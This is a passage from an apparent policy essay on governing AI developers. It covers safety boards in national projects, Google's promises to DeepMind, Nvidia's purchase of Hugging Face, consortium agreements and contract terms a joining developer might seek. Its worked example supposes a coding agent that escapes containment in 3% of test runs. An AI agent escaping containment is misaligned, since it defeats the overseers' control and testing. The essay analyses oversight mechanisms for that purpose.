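Defenders of the model can answer that seizure would frighten investors away from every other company in the country. If domestic pension funds also owned shares, millions of voters would have a reason to oppose seizure. And in a purely national project, foreigners would have no shares to lose. These are good reasons to prefer open investment to exclusion, but open investment protects foreigners' money much more than their safety. A host government could respect every shareholder's rights and still allow a run that the rest of the world considered reckless.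 Other governments that wanted the right to stop a run would have to negotiate it separately from buying shares.

#### A safety board

A safety board gives people whose job is to judge the danger the power to stop a run. Its members could be specialists, whereas a minister or a shareholder has many other concerns. The board would still need the same staff and information as other veto holders. It could use them well in a central project, because a single organisation would have all the relevant computers and records.

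A central project could also make it easier to stop. When several companies compete, each can say that a pause would only help the others. If one project has absorbed its domestic rivals, that argument applies only to foreign ones, and the project may have a large enough lead to wait a few months. Board members would then face less pressure than OpenAI's committee does.

The main difficulty is that the government would both run the project and protect the board. If the board stopped a training run while the country's intelligence service was reporting that a rival was three months behind, the president could order the run to continue, replace the board's members or ask the legislature to change the law. Secrecy would make this easier, because journalists and outside researchers might never learn of the disagreement. OpenAI's staff could threaten to move to Microsoft in 2023, but researchers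 in a national monopoly would have no comparable employer to go to.

A law could give the safety board's members long fixed terms and allow their removal only for misconduct, as many countries do for central bankers. It could also require the president to give written reasons for overriding a stop and send them to a legislative committee within a day. Central banks have often resisted leaders who wanted lower interest rates, so protecting members from removal can help. Governments have usually respected central banks' independence in peacetime but tolerated it much less during major wars. A president who thought the country was in a race for military survival might treat the safety board the same way.

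A project shared by several governments could protect its board better than one run by a single government. If each of seven states appointed one member and none could remove another state's appointee, no single leader could dismiss the whole board. The board could require five votes to approve a run and let any two members pause one. The state hosting the computers could still ignore an order to stop, so the other states would need a technical way to enforce it, such as jointly held keys.

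## What a developer should secure before joining

A developer joining an organisation that others already control has the most bargaining power before it signs. Once it has committed its staff, models and know-how, it will have to settle anything left open on worse terms.

### The hold-up problem

Economists call it a hold-up problem when one party makes an investment that is worth much less outside the relationship, and the other party uses that to demand better terms. A joining developer makes several investments of this kind. Its engineers adapt its model to the sponsor's chips and learn internal tools that no other company uses. It may also sign over its models and turn away other partners.

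Suppose staying independent is worth 100 to a developer. An offer to join an organisation is worth 120, of which 30 comes from a promise that the developer will control the safety tests. Without the promise, joining would be worth only 90 and the developer would stay out. A year after joining, leaving is worth only 40. If the organisation then withdraws the promise, the developer stays, because staying is still worth 90.

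An organisation can sincerely make a promise to a developer and drop it two years later under a new chief executive. The developer has some protection because breaking the promise would make the next developer harder to recruit, but only if outsiders can see what the organisation promised.

Sponsors can also depend on the developer. Researchers can usually move more easily than models or computers, as OpenAI's staff showed in 2023, so a developer whose value lies mostly in its people keeps more bargaining power than one that has handed over a valuable model.

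### What Google promised DeepMind

DeepMind negotiated from a strong position. Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google* that the London laboratory had plenty of cash in 2013 and planned to fund its research by designing games, so it did not need to sell. Efrati (2014) reported in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* that it also had a rival bidder. Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's three founders, spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms. Google bought the company in January 2014 for $600 million and agreed that it would operate as a separate entity.

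A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior barristers in London drew up. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it. Another source said all three founders sat on the board. Hassabis said in a 2015 interview that the terms of the sale ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology.

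The philosopher Nick Bostrom told The Guardian that he couldn't think of another small group that had set up such a mechanism when a large company bought it. He defended the panel's secrecy, arguing that a body concerned with long-term issues should be set up well rather than quickly. But the secrecy made it hard for outsiders to notice if Google broke the agreement.

If Hodson's source is right, the contract was unusually strong, but it had two likely weaknesses. It applied to AGI, so the panel may have had no say over earlier, ordinary models and products. Who could have enforced it is also unclear. Google owned DeepMind after the sale, and a subsidiary is unlikely to sue a parent that can replace its directors. The contract would have been much safer if the founders or the panel could have gone to court themselves to enforce it.

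DeepMind's health division made some weaker promises. Its software used hospital records to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. Mustafa Suleyman, the co-founder in charge, wrote in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. He also appointed an independent review panel. One member, Mike Bracken, asked for the powers of a non-executive director and, according to several people familiar with the event, resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was mostly window-dressing. DeepMind said it had no recollection of the request. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, defended it, saying members could speak publicly, which directors usually can't.

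In November 2018 Google announced its own health division, and five days later DeepMind announced that its health work would move there. It gave the hospitals three days' notice. The panel could criticise the move but not block it. The hospitals were better protected, because DeepMind said their contracts would move to Google only with their consent. Google didn't own the hospitals, and they had signed their own agreements.

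DeepMind's managers spent years seeking more independence for the whole laboratory. According to Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, their options included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by non-profit groups. The Wall Street Journal reported in *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy* that Google had ended the talks in April 2021. From then on, an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives was to review DeepMind's work.

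By then DeepMind had much less to bargain with than in 2013. It lost £282 million in 2017, and a source told Hodson that Alphabet had delayed the founders' payouts from the sale by two years, which would have made leaving more expensive. The talks also give some reason to doubt that the 2014 contract secured the founders' control over their most important technology, because with that control they would have had less reason to seek independence. However, they may have wanted control over products as well.

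Google DeepMind's employees run the review bodies described on its *Responsibility & Safety* page. Two executives chair a council that reviews projects, and Shane Legg, a co-founder, leads another on AGI safety. In August 2026, Axios reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* that Hassabis would become Alphabet's chief scientist and that Koray Kavukcuoglu would lead Google DeepMind, reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Any understanding that depended on Hassabis running Google DeepMind is presumably weaker now.

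In February 2025 Google also dropped the parts of its 2018 AI Principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. A year later the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to permit all lawful uses of their models. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes trying to stop Google from agreeing while he was a research scientist there. About 250 colleagues signed his petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms, which Hassabis passed to policy staff. By Turner's account nobody took it up, and by late April Google had signed a deal without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance by AI.

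That is one side's account, from someone who resigned over the deal. Google could reply that an elected government should decide which lawful uses are acceptable. It is unclear why the ban Hassabis described in 2015 did not prevent the deal. Perhaps it covered only technology from before the 2023 merger with Google Brain, the parties dropped it, or nobody who could enforce it tried.

| Promise | Form | What happened |
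|---|---|---|
| A panel would control AGI | Signed contract, according to one unnamed source | No public test |
| No military or intelligence use | Term of the sale, according to Hassabis | Google signed a Pentagon deal in 2026 |
| No AI for weapons | Google's own published policy | Google deleted it in 2025 |
| Patient data kept apart from Google | Public statement, plus contracts with hospitals | The division moved; contracts needed the hospitals' consent |
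| More legal independence | Negotiations only | Google ended them in 2021 |

A court could enforce only the sale terms and the hospital contracts, and the hospital contracts had the advantage that an outside party had a reason to enforce them.

### Nvidia's promises about Hugging Face

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is a current test of similar promises. Hugging Face hosts more than three million AI models, and much of its appeal is its neutrality between chipmakers, cloud companies and model builders. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, earlier turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia that valued the company at $7 billion, according to HotHardware's *It's Official*. In January 2026 Hugging Face executives were still describing neutrality as the platform's strength, according to Gizmodo's *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will Remain an Open Platform*. In September the company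 agreed to sell itself to Nvidia for $12.93 billion.

In a blog post announcing the deal, Nvidia promised that Hugging Face would remain open to the whole AI ecosystem. Developers would not need Nvidia chips to build on the platform or deploy through it, and it would continue to support every model builder as well as rival chips and clouds. These commitments are fairly specific, but in the post Nvidia does not offer Hugging Face a separate board or guardian body, say how long the promises will last or name anyone who could enforce them.

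Nvidia could also favour its own products without breaking its promises about openness. It might make its chips the default, or make models run a little faster on them, while every alternative remained available. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) points out that Nvidia will learn which models are trending and which datasets its customers download. The promises don't limit how Nvidia uses that information.

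Nvidia has a commercial reason to behave well, because developers who feel steered can move elsewhere. But their bargaining power is very uneven. Linåker and colleagues cite research showing that 1% of the models on the platform account for 99% of downloads. The builders of a few popular models could probably get written terms from Nvidia by negotiating together, while an ordinary user could not.

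The staff will have less freedom to leave. About $11.9 billion of the price goes to Hugging Face's investors, and up to about $1 billion in shares will help retain employees who join Nvidia, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*. Retention shares are normal in a takeover, but these employees are the people most likely to notice if Nvidia starts to favour its own chips.

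The deal should close in the first half of 2027, so there is still time to make the promises binding. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the Justice Department has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia a fundamental distribution point for AI. If the department concluded that the deal would, it could seek a court-approved settlement that made neutrality a legal duty. The inquiry may lead to nothing, and even if there were a settlement, normally the government could enforce it but Hugging Face's users could not.

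### Consortium agreements

Research partners who don't want to merge can sign a consortium agreement, in which each keeps its own staff and legal identity. Many EU-funded projects adapt a model agreement called DESCA. It gives the main decisions to a general assembly where each partner has one vote. Two-thirds of the members must attend, and a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast.

DESCA also gives each partner a limited veto. To use it, the partner must show that a decision would severely affect its own work, costs, liabilities, intellectual property or other legitimate interests. If the decision was on the original agenda, the partner must object during the meeting. A partner can't veto a finding that it has broken the agreement or the consequences of that finding.

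This veto suits ordinary research because it lets a partner protect itself without controlling everyone else's work, but it isn't designed to protect the public. A developer worried that a model could help criminals would have to argue that the release threatened its own liabilities or reputation. The developer would do better to have serious safety risks added to the grounds for a veto. DESCA also normally lets a partner with a valid objection delay another's publication by no more than 90 days, so anyone who wants to keep a dangerous result secret for longer needs a separate clause.

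Leaving a consortium is easier than leaving a company. Under DESCA, each partner owns the results it produces, and a partner that leaves voluntarily keeps its access rights to results produced before it left.

Linåker and colleagues studied open language-model projects and found that governance ranged from company control to grassroots coordination and varied in formality. They treat the model, data, software, evaluation, computing power and community as separate areas of collaboration, each of which can involve different people. A developer could therefore own the dataset and still have no say over the tests. Its agreement should name who controls each area and let the partners replace a coordinator that a competitor buys. Such a purchase is a realistic possibility because a coordinator can be a company, as Hugging Face was in the BigScience project.

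### Terms to seek

A developer joining a company as a part-owner needs more protection than DESCA offers. It should put its main rights in the company's charter where it can. In 2024 a Delaware court struck down approval rights that a company had given its founder in a separate contract, because the rights took too much power from the board. Delaware changed its law that year to allow such contracts, but rights in a charter are still harder to challenge.

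The list of reserved matters should cover large training runs, risky internal uses and restarting any evaluation after a containment failure, as well as releases. This prevents the organisation from consulting the developer only once a model is finished. Staff may not recognise that a decision is on the list, so the developer should also be able to call in decisions on its own initiative.

To use those rights, the developer needs test logs and timely incident reports. Otherwise it will have to rely on somebody else's summary when it votes. A contract term guaranteeing these records won't help if the developer has nobody to read them, so a small developer should budget for at least two people to do this.

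If the safety lead can be appointed or dismissed only with the developer's consent, a chief executive cannot act alone to replace an awkward reviewer. But the chief executive could keep the lead in place and move the lead's staff, budget and duties to someone else, so the consent clause should treat a large cut in the role as a dismissal.

Protected safety funding prevents the organisation from promising computing power for safety work and then refusing each request for it, as OpenAI reportedly did with its Superalignment team. The most likely failure is that the organisation relabels other work as safety work to use the money. An annual audit by someone the developer helps choose would make this harder.

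A lock on amendments stops the organisation from weakening the safety policy, or the developer's own rights, without the developer's consent. The organisation might still avoid the lock by adopting a second, weaker policy or moving the risky work to a sister company. The lock should therefore cover any replacement policy and every company in the group.

The developer must be a party to the contract to have standing to enforce it, and disputes need a decision within days. Several arbitration bodies can appoint an emergency arbitrator within a day or two, who usually rules in about two weeks. Arbitration can still fail if the arbitrator can only award money, because a developer may lose nothing itself when a model harms strangers. The contract should therefore let the arbitrator order the organisation to stop.

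The rights should also survive a merger or stock market listing. The surviving company in a merger normally takes on existing contracts, but a buyer that buys only the assets takes on only the obligations it accepts. Rights attached to preferred shares usually end when those shares convert at a listing. Even a right that survives may achieve little if the new owner controls everything else, as Ben & Jerry's directors found under Unilever.

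Exit rights address the hold-up problem most directly. The developer should be able to leave with its staff, the models it brought, a licence to what it helped build and the right to publish its research. The organisation then has more to lose by breaking a promise. Exit can fail if employees would forfeit their shares by leaving or cannot work for a competitor. California courts generally refuse to enforce non-compete clauses, but English courts may enforce reasonable ones. Leaving with a dangerous model also creates a second copy of it, so a neutral custodian might hold the files for such models until a reviewer approves their use.

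| Term | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Reserved matters before release | Cases: the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal evaluation |
| Test results and incident reports | Cases: OpenAI's missed warnings in May and June 2026 |
| Say over the safety lead | Mostly reasoning |
| Protected safety funding | Cases: the Superalignment team |
| Lock on amendments | Cases: Anthropic's pause pledge, Google's AI Principles |
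| Fast disputes and standing | Cases for deadlines (*Musk v. Altman*); reasoning for emergency arbitration |
| Survival through merger or listing | Cases: DeepMind Health, Anthropic's preferred-share seat |
| Exit with staff, models and publications | Mostly reasoning, with some support from OpenAI's staff revolt |

The cases show what went wrong where a term was weak or missing. They are weaker evidence that the term would have worked.

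### A disputed release

Suppose a developer owns 15% of a laboratory and fills one of its seven board seats. The laboratory wants to publish a coding agent's files in ten days. Its staff have run 20 containment tests and seen no escapes. Unknown to them, the agent escapes in 3% of runs. An agent with that escape rate would pass all 20 tests about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰), so the staff's report of no escapes is accurate but not very informative.

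Under a weak contract, the laboratory must consult the developer "in good faith" and send it the board papers five days before a vote. The developer's director asks for more tests and is outvoted six to one. The developer's 15% stake doesn't help, because shareholders don't vote on releases. Even if they did, and a release needed two-thirds of the votes, the developer could block it only with allies holding more than 18.3% of the shares. Its stake might never change a result, like that of the state whose 13% never affected a two-thirds vote. The developer could sue, but the laboratory did consult it, and the files would be public before a court ruled.

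A strong contract would make release a reserved matter and give the developer access to the test logs and computing time to run its own tests.

| Day | What happens under the strong contract |
|---|---|
| 0 | The laboratory gives notice of the release and shares its test logs |
| 7 | The developer finishes 200 tests and finds six escapes |
| 8 | It objects in writing, which puts the release on hold |
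| 10 | A referee named in the contract takes the case |
| 24 | The referee rules |

The developer wants to stop the release completely. The referee instead lets the laboratory offer the agent as a hosted service without network access. The laboratory could never recall the agent's files once it published them, so the referee holds them back until a corrected version completes 300 tests without an escape. That would show with about 95% confidence that the escape rate was below 1%.

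The hosted service starts 14 days late. If each day costs the laboratory $2 million, the delay costs $28 million, and the developer bears $4.2 million of that through its shares. Any payment that depends on the release date should move back by the same 14 days, as in the earlier milestone example.

The strong contract worked here only because the developer could run 200 tests in a week. A developer with the same rights but no testers would have read the report of 20 clean runs and probably voted for the release.

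### Obstruction and the option of not joining

The other owners could reasonably object that these terms let a newcomer obstruct a laboratory it barely understands. Weiss distinguishes decision-makers with bad incentives from those who know too little to decide well, and a joining developer may have both problems. It may sell a competing product, and it will know less about the laboratory's systems than the staff do.

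In the dispute above, suppose the developer had no safety concern but would earn an extra $15 million from its own product during the delay. After paying its $4.2 million share of the cost, it would gain $10.8 million by obstructing. If the contract charged $30 million for an objection that the referee found baseless, obstruction would lose money on average if the referee recognised such objections more than 36% of the time. The charge should apply only to objections made without reasonable evidence. If it applied to every failed objection, an honest developer might stay silent about a real danger.

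Obstruction would get worse as more developers join, because later joiners will probably ask for the same rights and their mistaken objections would add up, as in the earlier illustration with five key holders. The laboratory could avoid this by having all the joiners share one safety representative and by ending a developer's rights once it sells most of its stake.

Weiss also warns that unusual control structures may drive away money and talent. That is a good reason for a developer to ask for a short hold and a referee rather than a permanent veto, which investors would find much harder to accept. It is a weaker reason to give up incident reports or exit rights, since these don't let anyone block a decision.

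A developer can also decline to join. It could license its model to the laboratory, sign a consortium agreement for one project, or take a sponsor's money while remaining independent. Jeff Dean chose something close to the last option when he left Google in 2026 to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. Axios reported that Google would invest in the company and provide its cloud computing. Discovery Loop will have its own board, but the company may come to depend on Google's computers.

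A developer that stays out may never get enough computing power alone, and the laboratory may find a less careful partner. Some developers will join hoping to influence safety through persuasion, which can work when the leadership is sympathetic. Turner's experience is a warning against relying on persuasion, since 250 signatures and a detailed proposal apparently changed nothing.

Joining in stages is a useful compromise. A developer could send a small team first and keep its main model outside for a year, while it learns whether the laboratory keeps its promises. In the earlier illustration, leaving might then be worth 95 to the developer instead of 40. The laboratory could no longer withdraw the safety promise without losing the developer, because staying would be worth only 90.

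If the laboratory will agree to only two of the terms, the developer should probably choose incident reports and exit rights. The developer would learn from the reports when something had gone wrong, and the right to leave would give the laboratory a reason to take the developer's objections seriously. If the laboratory refuses both, a licence is probably the better deal.
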